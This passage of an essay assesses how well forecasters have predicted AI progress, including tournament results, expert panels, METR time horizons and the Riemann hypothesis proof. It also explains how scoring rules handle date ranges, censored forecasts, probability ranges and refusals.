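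To test the method, Farmer and Lafond made forecasts from past years using only the data available at the time, and compared the errors with those the formula predicted. They had to allow for shocks that partly carry over from one year to the next, which widens the forecast ranges. With that change, the predicted and actual errors agreed well. After they divided each technology's errors by its own volatility, technologies as different as chemicals and computer hardware followed the same curve.

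This is the best evidence that unpredictability can be measured by degree. But it covers only technologies that lasted long enough to leave a cost record, and failed inventions usually left none. AGI has no cost record either. The method could forecast the price of computing power in 2035, but forecasting AGI would also require knowing how much computing power it needs, which is what the experts disagree about.

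### What is left for the agnostic

Recorded claims that a technology would never work usually had a condition attached, and the condition mattered a good deal. Rutherford was right that proton beams were a poor way to get energy from atoms, but his claim was no guide to other methods. Newcomb limited his claim about flight to known materials and was still wrong, because he misjudged what people could already do with them. A modern equivalent would be the claim that current methods will never produce AGI, which could be right without indicating when AGI will arrive.

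Statements of the form "not for a long time" have the clearest record, and it is mixed. Published lists of future inventions have been too optimistic in most fields. The main exception has been computing, so the record supports scepticism about AI less than its overall result would suggest. The exception doesn't fully support optimism either, because Simon's failed predictions were also about computers. People predicted the spread of computers much more accurately than they predicted computers' ability to think.

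Hardly anyone put a purely agnostic statement in a form that could be checked. Wright's vow was about his own ability, and he broke it. Newcomb came closest when he wrote in 1901 that progress in the new century would be "along lines that no one can anticipate". His evidence was that even the wisest person a hundred years earlier, predicting the future, would have thought of flying machines but not of the steamship, the railway, the telegraph or the telephone. This was at least half wrong. In a poem published in 1791, the English physician Erasmus Darwin predicted that steam would soon "drag the slow barge, or drive the rapid car", and inventors had already tried out steamboats. Darwin also expected steam to carry people through the air and did not mention telephones, which fits Newcomb's account.

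Systematic reviews of past forecasts can't show how claims of unpredictability turned out, because reviewers keep only statements specific enough to judge. Kott and Perconti left out a 1992 assessment by the defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich because it gave no date for its predictions, though they call some of them prescient. They would also have had to leave out a 1992 statement that nobody could know what weapons armies would have in 2020.

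## How forecasters have done against simple baselines, in general and on AI

Researchers can test the claim that nobody can predict a subject by collecting dated probabilities before the events and comparing them with what a simple rule would have produced. If the forecasters do no better than the rule, the claim was right about that subject over that number of years. How much the test shows depends on the rule. Beating a rule that gives every outcome the same probability shows only that forecasters know something. "No change" and "the trend continues" are harder to beat, because the world often stays the same or continues on trend.

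### Experts on world politics

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began a study partly to test what he called radical scepticism, the view that people who forecast politics do little better than chance. Over about two decades, he collected more than 27,000 forecasts from 284 people who earned their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. For a typical question, they gave probabilities for three outcomes, such as a country's military spending rising, falling or staying about the same.

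Tetlock published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which is best known for comparing the experts to a dart-throwing chimpanzee. The comparison stands for giving each of three possible outcomes an equal chance, a baseline the experts beat only narrowly. They were better at telling likelier outcomes from less likely ones, but their calibration was worse. Things they called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time. Tetlock found no subject on which they clearly beat a rule that extended the recent trend, and formal statistical models did better still. Specialists scored about the same as well-informed people forecasting outside their field, though both groups did much better than students who had read a short briefing.

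Most of this fits radical scepticism, but some people were consistently better than others. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who explain everything by one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many small ones. The foxes scored better, and the hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions in their own field. The link between thinking style and accuracy is evidence that the outcomes were not pure chance.

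Tetlock's later work found more skill, but over shorter periods. From 2011, an American intelligence research agency ran tournaments on geopolitical questions that mostly resolved within a year. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that superforecasters, the top 2% in accuracy, went on performing well for several years. But in *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner said there was no evidence that anyone could forecast politics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the very obvious.

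In 2023, Tetlock and three co-authors checked the accuracy of 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts he had collected in 1988 and 1997. Their paper, *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, covers the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders. They chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being accurate. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. On subjects where specialists had no advantage to begin with, accuracy fell faster as the forecast period grew longer.

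So expertise can help over decades on some subjects, though when the outcome rarely changes, experts can beat generalists more easily than they can beat a forecast of "no change". One plausible reason expertise helps with nuclear weapons is that building a bomb takes one of a small number of governments years of expensive work, which specialists can watch. AI forecasters can also watch a few organisations spend a great deal of money, but nobody is sure what it takes to build AGI, whereas physicists know how to build a bomb.

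### Predicting individual lives

Radical sceptics have better evidence from sociology. In 2020 the sociologist Matthew Salganik and many co-authors published *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, which used data from the Fragile Families study of American children followed from birth. They gave 160 teams nearly 13,000 variables on about 4,200 families, covering the child's birth to age nine. The teams also saw six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and material hardship, for half of the families, and had to predict them for the other half.

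The organisers scored the teams with the skill formula, using squared errors, and took the average outcome among the known families as the baseline. The best models had a skill of about 0.2 on hardship and school grades and about 0.05 on the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well. The teams tended to make their biggest mistakes on the same families, whatever method they used.

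This is about as good a test of "nobody can predict this" as anyone has run, since the teams had rich data, modern methods and a common target, yet predicted only slightly better than a crude rule. It doesn't show whether life is inherently unpredictable or the survey left out something important, such as a supportive neighbour. Its relevance to AI is limited because the teams were predicting differences between families, whereas AI forecasters are extending a single history, with trends to work from but no second case to compare.

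### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, already mentioned for its extinction estimates, also asked its 169 participants about nearer-term events. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what happened in AI. Three of the four AI questions concerned benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions across many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth asked when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

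| Outcome | Superforecasters | Log score | Domain experts | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH result | 9.3% | 2.38 | 21.4% | 1.54 |
| MMLU result | 7.2% | 2.63 | 25% | 1.39 |
| QuALITY result | 20.1% | 1.60 | 43.5% | 0.83 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 3.77 | 8.6% | 2.45 |

Both groups underestimated progress every time, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. A forecast of 50% for each of these outcomes would have had a log score of 0.69, better than any score in the table.

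An agnostic could have done better on the olympiad than either group. Suppose that in 2022 someone with no idea when an AI would win gold had spread their probability evenly over the 25 years from 2023 to 2047. They would have given 3/25, or 12%, to gold by the end of 2025, for a log score of 2.12. Spreading the probability over a century would have given 3% and a score of 3.51, worse than the experts' score but better than the superforecasters'. The agnostic beats the superforecasters with any spread of up to 130 years, and the experts with any spread of up to 34.

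The forecasters did badly on the olympiad question, but it is one question, and people remember it because the answer was a surprise. Many of the other questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. If an agnostic gives 12% to such an event and a superforecaster gives 2.3%, the superforecaster's log score is better by about 0.10 each time. Sixteen of these questions make up for the whole difference on the olympiad. Someone who spreads probability evenly over everything they don't understand will occasionally score very well, but will score worse than the forecasters the rest of the time.

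Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical individual did not beat a simple algorithm that predicted no change, or one that continued the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about rare events and slow-moving quantities, which suit such algorithms. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This was enough to give weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but not that it beat the trend algorithm.

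"No change" had a good average but would have been a terrible forecast for the AI benchmarks. The forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million and 0.60 million. As in older technology forecasts, the worst errors came from expecting too much of heavy equipment and too little of computing.

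The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run risk estimates to trust, but the correlations between the two were all close to zero. An agnostic can fairly say that three years of results have not helped settle whether the chance of extinction from AI is nearer 3% or 0.38%.

### A standing panel of experts

The tournament was a single event, and its AI questions went out of date within a few years. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the same institute started in June 2025, asks its members new questions every month and sometimes repeats old ones. Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. They also survey superforecasters and members of the public. For quantities such as electricity use, each person gives a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile.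 The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote out their reasons. Murphy's co-authors include Tetlock, Salganik and Arvind Narayanan, who approves of forecasting milestones.

The paper splits the variation in the experts' forecasts into two parts. One comes from each expert's own uncertainty and the other from the experts' disagreement with one another:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of their central estimates.

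Suppose one expert expects AGI around 2035 and another around 2049, each with a standard deviation of seven years, or a variance of 49. Their central estimates are each seven years from the midpoint, so the variance between the experts is also 49. The total variance is 98, which gives a standard deviation of almost ten years. The real panel's split was nearly the same, with 49% of the variation within forecasters and 51% between them. An expert who took colleagues' views as seriously as their own would therefore need a range about 40% wider. This calculation quantifies Toby Ord's argument for broad timelines.

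The experts' professions don't explain their disagreement, since computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave much the same spread of answers. In the paper, experts gave a 28% chance that AI in 2030 would still be close to its 2025 abilities, and a 23% chance of a rapid scenario resembling what the heads of AI companies were predicting. Eighteen months later, the first scenario already looks very unlikely.

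*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 the panel's superforecasters and experts both gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. The superforecasters' median date was slightly earlier, 2047 compared with the experts' 2050, although they had been the more sceptical group about AI in the 2022 tournament. Since summer 2025, they had also changed their forecasts of how much AI would matter by 2040, measured on a ten-level scale, more than the experts had.

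That scale gives a forecast of something close to transformative AI. Its ninth level is for a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and its tenth is for something as important as the rise of humans. On average, experts gave a 24% chance to the ninth level and 11% to the tenth, so 35% to at least the ninth by 2040. Their AGI answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (0.25 × 0.8, since their dates assume that AGI arrives). The 35% is an average and the 20% comes from medians, so they aren't strictly comparable, but many panellists seem to expect AI to transform society without first meeting the panel's demanding definition of AGI. 2050 is therefore probably too late to quote as the experts' date for transformative AI.

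### The Riemann hypothesis

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution of each of seven famous unsolved mathematical problems, the Millennium Prize Problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked its panel whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve another (*Wave 2*, 2025). The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts said 50% or more, and another quarter said 10% or less.

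The optimists cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. One of the other forecasters cited the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the problems.

Two simple baselines show how much of the panel's forecasts was due to AI. The first uses the record since the prize began, which is one Millennium Prize Problem solved in 25 years. If that rate of 1/25 a year holds steady, the chance of at least one more solution within *t* years is 1 − e^(−*t*/25). Dan Mayland, a superforecaster on the panel, objected in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that the problems are much older than the prize, about a hundred years on average.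 The second baseline therefore counts one solution in about 700 problem-years (seven problems at about a hundred years each). At that rate, the six remaining problems would produce one solution about every 117 years.

| | By 2027 | By 2030 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Mayland | 2% | 40% | 80% |
| One solution every 25 years | 9% | 19% | 46% |
| One solution every 117 years | 2% | 4% | 12% |

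The rules use no information about AI, and they count solutions by unaided mathematicians, which the panel's question excluded. Yet the median expert's odds for 2027 and 2030 are almost the same as those from the rule that gives higher odds. Most experts seem to have expected AI to make a difference to these problems mainly in the 2030s.

In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked on with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, one of the seven problems, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the work to the right setting and that Claude then far outpaced him near the end. The proof is written in a form that a computer can check line by line, and the volunteers who maintain the checking software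 have confirmed that it is correct.

The proof came 17 months after the Clay president's remark, which he could defend only by saying he meant a distance in ability, not in time. The head of DeepMind was much closer, though the company and the problem were not the ones people expected. On Metaculus, the crowd's date for the Riemann hypothesis was still in the 2040s in July 2026 and about 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz notes that many people on the site don't keep their forecasts up to date, so the crowd's real view was probably somewhat earlier, but still well after 2026.

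### How the question resolves

The expert panel's forecasters may still score well, because their question depends on the prize rules. Mayland explains that the Clay Institute must accept the solution, which it will do only after publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. Only a solution published by the end of 2025 could count by 2027, so the answer for 2027 is almost certain to be no, even though AI helped to solve one of the problems a year before the deadline.

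The median expert's 10% gets a log score of 0.11 if the answer is no (lower is better). If the question had been about the mathematics alone, the answer would already be yes and the same 10% would score 2.30. Mayland's 2% can't be scored on the mathematics, because he chose it after reading the rules, which made him confident that nothing could qualify in time.

The 2030 question is still open. Alpöge would have to publish in a suitable journal by the end of 2028, and the institute would then have to act promptly. It took more than seven years to award its only prize so far, for the Poincaré conjecture. Five specialists would also have to agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably impossible to produce without it. Alpöge's account strongly suggests that it was. So a forecaster who gave 20% in 2025 because they thought AI was bad at mathematics could still score well if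 publication or the award is delayed. A grader who wants to learn about forecasting AI should score the proof and the prize separately.

Metaculus's median date for a proof, 2045, was wrong by nearly two decades, but an agnostic who relied only on the problem's age would have done worse. The hypothesis had been open for 167 years, so the rule that the remaining time scales with the elapsed time would have given a proof within the next year a chance of 1/168, or 0.6%. If the crowd expected the same chance of a proof every year, its median implies about 3.6% for the next year. Its log score would be 3.3 against the rule's 5.1, where lower is better.

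Claude did worse than both. Mowshowitz shows a forecast in which Claude gave a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day window, for a log score of 7.6, and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Assuming a constant chance each year, the crowd's final median of 2035 implies about 0.8% for 40 days. On reflection, Claude thought its biggest mistake was not considering why anyone was asking, since a question about an imminent proof is evidence that one may already exist.

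### METR's time horizons

Most people who forecast AI's progress in engineering, rather than mathematics, use the time horizons that METR publishes. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each of a large set of tasks, most of them in software. For each AI model, it then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time, as *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is shorter because it requires a higher success rate.

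In spring 2026, the expert panel forecast the longest 80% horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the growth that the panel expected by the end of the year had happened in under three weeks.

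The panel's forecast of a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies doubling about every seven months, the rate METR (2026) gives for 2019 to 2025. The experts had in effect continued the long-run trend and given little weight to the faster growth since 2024.

Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 estimate of 2050 for transformative AI Yudkowsky attacked, also concluded that she had underestimated growth in the 50% horizon. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she describes a forecast she made in January for the end of the year. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 by year-end. Because recent growth might have been faster than the long-run trend, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and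 she judged her forecast much too conservative.

METR published its newest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of these tasks is doubling every 3.6 months. That puts the result near the top of Cotra's range with over a month of the year left.

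A trend rule's prediction depends on which trend it uses. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) gave three doubling times, all available to anyone forecasting 2026. Starting from the five-hour model of November 2025, they imply the following for November 2026.

| Trend | Doubling time | Implied horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | 210 days | 17 hours |
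| During 2024 | 185 days | 20 hours |
| During 2025 | 135 days | 33 hours |
| Reported in November 2026 | | about 40 hours |

Extrapolating the most recent trend a year ahead came within about 20% of the reported figure, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can predict AI progress. But nobody could be sure in 2025 that the fast trend was the right one to extrapolate. Greenblatt had taken seriously an even faster case, in which horizons would reach eight hours by August 2025, but they did not.

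The measurements are also shaky. As of January 2026, METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way but changed the doubling times by less than 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Some of the early doublings in the chart were therefore easier than the later ones, and a forecaster who extended the early trend was relying on them.

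### Benchmarks and real work

The sceptics' best evidence concerns the 80% horizon. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on how AI performs at work in OpenAI and Google. The estimated horizons are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Faisal gives the observed horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google.

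Multiplying these out gives estimated horizons of roughly nine hours and six hours, about two to two and a half times the panel's forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026. The median expert had not expected an eight-hour horizon at 80% until 2030, and the median superforecaster had not expected it until 2028. Judged by the benchmark, the panel was much too cautious. But 3.4 hours would have been more than ten times too high as a forecast of how long a task AI could reliably finish in an ordinary working day at an AI company.

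The new METR results show a similar division. METR added tasks that need judgement and whose answers a computer can't check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated one recent model's designs "borderline above the bar", when a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Forecasters still have no trend to extend, because there are only a few such tasks and no long record.

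The forecasters' errors are limited evidence about AGI, because benchmarks, olympiad problems and the Riemann hypothesis all have checkable answers, and companies can train AI on such problems automatically. If progress on judgement is much slower, someone who expected too little from AI in mathematics might still be right to expect AGI in the 2040s. If skill with checkable problems makes AI better at building AI, as Yudkowsky argued after the Riemann proof, they would be wrong about AGI too.

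### Bias or unpredictability

People who believe in forecasting can point out that the errors on AI have mostly been in the same direction. The tournament's participants, the Metaculus crowd, Cotra and the expert panel all expected things later than they happened. A consistent bias can be corrected, so someone who is always three years late can become perfect by moving each forecast three years earlier. But the average squared error of a set of forecasts equals the square of their average error plus the variance of the errors, and the correction removes only the first part. Forecasts that are nine years late, one year late and four years early are two years late on average, but moving them all two years earlier removes only about an eighth of their squared error.

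AI forecasters are somewhere between these two cases. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a survey in which more than 400 people forecast AI's progress in 2025. Their median forecasts were about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. The respondents were not typical, since their median date for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task was 2030, but their forecasts show that not everyone underestimates AI progress.

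The errors in the same direction are less independent than they look. All four groups were surprised by much the same thing, how quickly AI improved at problems with checkable answers, so their errors are closer to one piece of evidence about bias than four. The size of the correction is also hard to know in advance. Cotra knew that the trend might have sped up and added a few hours to her forecast, but she needed to double it. Somebody who had learned from the olympiad to move every date in mathematics ten years earlier would still have put the Riemann hypothesis in the 2030s.

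That is the strongest evidence for the agnostics. A crowd can know that its forecasts tend to be late and still be wrong by decades about a particular famous result. Yudkowsky, as Mowshowitz quotes him, adds that people had for decades named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. If so, nobody can dismiss it as a surprise that critics picked out afterwards.

The agnostics' evidence applies less well to quantities measured every few months. A forecaster in late 2025 could have predicted with some confidence that the 50% horizon would be between 15 and 45 hours a year later, and could have acted on that. Results that depend on a new idea, such as a proof, came with almost no warning. The experts whom Sarma and colleagues describe disagreed about which kind of event AGI is, and the forecasting record so far isn't enough to settle the question.

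Accuracy over one year also doesn't show whose long-run dates to trust. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. Short-run accuracy in the 2022 tournament was similarly unrelated to views on risk. The tournament's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%. If he does, their log scores (lower is better) will be 4.61 and 2.41 respectively, and if he does not, 0.01 and 0.09.

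## Scoring ranges, refusals and very small probabilities

Graders could score the tournament and panel forecasts because each one attached a probability to a question with a definite answer. People who call AI unpredictable rarely answer in that form. Some give a range of dates spanning half a century, others give a range of probabilities, and others decline to answer. Narayanan and Kapoor add that nobody can check even a precise probability if it is small enough. Arithmetic mostly determines how far a grader can score each of these responses.

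### Wide ranges of dates

It is tempting to think that nobody can lose with a wide enough forecast. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain a rule that prevents this, which they recommend for forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths. Suppose a forecaster gives a range from *l* to *u*, with a chance of α/2 that the outcome falls below it and the same chance that it falls above. The interval score, where lower is better, is

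(*u* − *l*) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome misses the range).

For an 80% range, α is 0.2, so each year of width adds one penalty point and each year by which the range misses the outcome adds ten. Here are the scores of two forecasters who give 80% ranges for the arrival of AGI.

| AGI arrives in | Range 2028 to 2075 | Range 2030 to 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 47 | 6 |
| 2040 | 47 | 46 |
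| 2041 | 47 | 56 |
| 2060 | 47 | 246 |
| 2080 | 97 | 446 |

The narrow range missed a 2040 arrival by four years and still scores slightly better than the wide one that contained it.

The factor of ten makes the rule proper. Moving the upper end of the range one year later adds one penalty point for certain and removes ten if AGI arrives after that. The move lowers the expected penalty as long as the chance of a later arrival is above one in ten. The best upper end is therefore the date with a 10% chance of a later arrival, which is where an 80% range should end.

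Toby Ord's 80% interval runs from about 2029 to 2126, so he can't score better than 97. The forecaster who said 2030 to 2036 will beat him if AGI arrives by 2045. Ord still has no reason to regret his wide range, because he gives a 10% chance to arrival after 2126. The narrow forecaster would then miss by at least 90 more years than Ord, and that possibility alone worsens the narrow forecaster's expected score by 90 points relative to Ord's.

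The comparison also depends on how the grader measures time. If the grader uses the logarithm of the wait from 2026, so that missing by a factor of two gets the same penalty at any distance, the wide range scores better for arrivals from 2039 instead of 2041. Both versions are proper, but Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the grader has to choose the rule before the outcome is known.

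A single range also gives no credit for predicting where in the range the outcome falls. The COVID-19 forecasters therefore submitted a median and eleven ranges, which graders can combine into a weighted interval score. This score can rank forecasts differently from the log score when all of them are badly wrong. Bracher and colleagues compare a spread-out forecast centred on 60 cases with a narrower one centred on 80, and suppose that the true number is 190. The log score slightly favours the forecast centred on 60, because its longer tail gave 190 more probability. The weighted interval score favours the one centred on 80, because it was closer. A hospital that prepared for the pessimistic end of each forecast would have had 118 beds with the forecast centred on 60 and 128 with the other, so the closer forecast would have left it less short of beds.

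The interval score breaks down if the event never happens, because the miss keeps growing forever. Ines, whose curve reaches only 85% by 2100, may not be able to state an upper end for an 80% range.

### Scoring a date before it arrives

A grader can start scoring AGI forecasts before AGI arrives by adding up the Brier scores for the years on the forecaster's curve that have already passed. This amounts to cutting off the continuous ranked probability score at the present. Each year without AGI adds the square of the probability that the forecaster gave to AGI arriving by that year.

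Suppose Ines fills in the early part of her curve, and two other people, one expecting AGI early and one late, write down theirs.

| By the end of | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | 40% | 55% | 65% | 72% |
| Ines | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
| Late | 1% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 5% |

At the end of 2031, their totals would be as follows.

| | Early | Ines | Late |
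|---|---|---|---|
| AGI has not arrived | 1.44 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| AGI arrived in 2030 | 0.70 | 1.24 | 1.83 |

Five quiet years would be strong evidence against the early forecaster but would barely separate Ines from the late one.

*Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) calls rules of this kind locally proper. They reward forecasters for reporting what they believe up to the cut-off, and nothing forecast after it affects the score. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 and someone who thinks it will never come would score the same in 2031 if they gave the same probabilities for dates up to then.

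Scoring rules can easily handle the cut-off wrongly. *Countdown Regression* (2018) proposed a rule for medical forecasts that scores the whole forecast curve if the event has happened and only the part before the cut-off if it has not. It described the rule as proper, but Waghmare and Ziegel report that later work found it improper. The years after the cut-off count only if the event has already happened, in which case the right answer for them is always yes. A forecaster therefore does best to claim 100% for all of those years, whatever they believe. Jonkers (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, fixes this by cutting off the forecast in the same way as the outcome before scoring it. In his experiments, the corrected scores ranked the ideal forecast first, while some improvised ones reversed the order.

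Another mistake is to score only events that have happened. In one simulation in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, that would leave about 21% of 10,000 cases. These events came early, so the method favours forecasters who habitually predict early dates. Public discussion of AI forecasts probably has some of this bias, because people seldom look up old forecasts about things AI still can't do, where those who said "not yet" have been right so far. Questions with fixed deadlines, like those of the 2022 tournament, avoid the problem.

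### Ranges of probability

An agnostic who puts the chance of AGI by 2035 between 10% and 60% gives the grader two numbers instead of one, for the reasons that defenders of imprecise probability give. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler cite a theorem that Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 against strictly proper rules for ranges. The theorem covers any rule that gives ranges ordinary numerical scores that change smoothly as the range changes.

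Any such rule gives each range one score if the event happens and another if it doesn't. Suppose a range starts at 20% to 40% and widens gradually to 20% to 60%, then its lower end rises until it is 40% to 60%, and finally both ends slide back down to 20% to 40%. The score for "happens" changes smoothly and returns to its starting value, so two different ranges along the way must share the same score for "happens". If one of them scores better when the event doesn't happen, a forecaster who honestly holds the other would never lose, and might gain, by reporting the better-scoring range. If they are equal there too, the rule gives no reason to report one rather than the other. Single probabilities avoid this because they lie on a line, so the score for "happens" can improve steadily from 0% to 100% without returning to an earlier value.

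The range from 0 to 1, which amounts to saying "I don't know", is the hardest to score. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) requires an honest report to score at least as well, in expectation, as any other report under every probability in the forecaster's range. The range from 0 to 1 includes certainty that the event won't happen and certainty that it will, so "0 to 1" must score at least as well as every other report in either case. Someone who believes exactly 30% will have no reason to say "0 to 1" instead only if 30% gets the same score. The rule therefore gives the same score to every forecast that leaves both outcomes open, which makes it useless.

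Calibration has a similar loophole. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) counts a set of ranges as calibrated if the number of events that happen lies between the sum of the lower ends and the sum of the upper ends. Someone who says "10% to 60%" about twenty questions passes if between two and twelve of the events happen, and someone who says "0% to 100%" about all of them passes whatever happens.

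Researchers have responded by asking for less or by using more information. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, describe a method that identifies someone's range but doesn't score it. They offer to score a single number with an ordinary strictly proper rule, and ask which numbers the person would consider reporting. Under each probability in the range, reporting that probability gives the best expected score, so the acceptable numbers are exactly the range.

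The same paper works out which number an agnostic would pick if forced to give just one and wanting to limit the worst expected score. Under the Brier score, a range of 0% to 100% gives 50%, which guarantees a score of 0.25, and a range of 10% to 30% gives 30%, the end nearest to 50%. Under another strictly proper rule, 0% to 100% gives about 58%. Because the answer depends on the scoring rule, neither 50% nor 58% is an opinion about AGI.

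Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, argue that a range can be scored only in relation to a decision. The person using the forecast chooses the action with the best worst case, and the forecast's score is the resulting loss. The monitoring policy discussed earlier has a break-even probability of about 5%, so an official who puts the risk at 2.6% to 33% and one who puts it at 12% would both adopt it and get the same score. Honest reporting never does worse than an alternative on any decision, and for every alternative that really differs, it does better on at least one decision. Fröhlich and Williamson call a forecaster calibrated if the forecaster could insure users against losses from following the forecasts, at prices based on those forecasts, and break even in the long run. With single probabilities, the forecast that leads to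 the best decisions is also calibrated, but with ranges it may not be.

Singh and colleagues use random choice to restore a strict incentive for honest reporting. If the user of a forecast always takes the middle of the range, "10% to 60%" and "30% to 40%" both become 35% and get the same score, so the forecaster has no reason to report the real ends. If the user instead picks a point in the range at random after seeing the report, both ends affect the expected score, and the forecaster does best by reporting the honest range.

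Scoring a range at a randomly drawn point works only if forecasters evaluate each draw using the matching point in their own range, which an agnostic may see no reason to do. Suppose every point is equally likely to be drawn and the drawn point gets a Brier score, where lower is better. "0 to 1" then averages 1/3 whether or not the event happens, while a plain 50% always scores 1/4, so an agnostic who cared only about the final score would say 50%.

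Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler would rather relax the standard, so that a rational person need only think their own belief at least as accurate as any other, not strictly more accurate. That seems sensible, but it leaves graders without a ranking. For questions about AGI, graders could score both ends of the range. A forecast of "10% to 60%" that AGI arrives by 2035 gets a Brier score between 0.16 and 0.81 if it does and between 0.01 and 0.36 if it doesn't. A forecast of "0 to 1" gets a score between 0 and 1 either way.

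### Refusals

A grader can set a score for passing so that people who decline to answer are included. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p*, their expected Brier score from an honest answer is *p*(1 − *p*), which is worst, at 0.25, when *p* is 50%. If passing scores 0.25, nobody gains by passing. If it scores 0.16, a forecaster should pass when their *p* is between 20% and 80%, because *p*(1 − *p*) is then more than 0.16. If it scores 0, everyone should pass on every question.

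A refusal is therefore informative when the penalty for it is known. Someone who accepts a penalty of 0.16 instead of giving a probability of AGI by 2035 is acting as if that probability were neither very low nor very high, so they can't consistently plan as if AGI were decades away. The inference is weaker for someone who holds no single probability, because they may be refusing for that reason, and the grader can't tell which reason applies.

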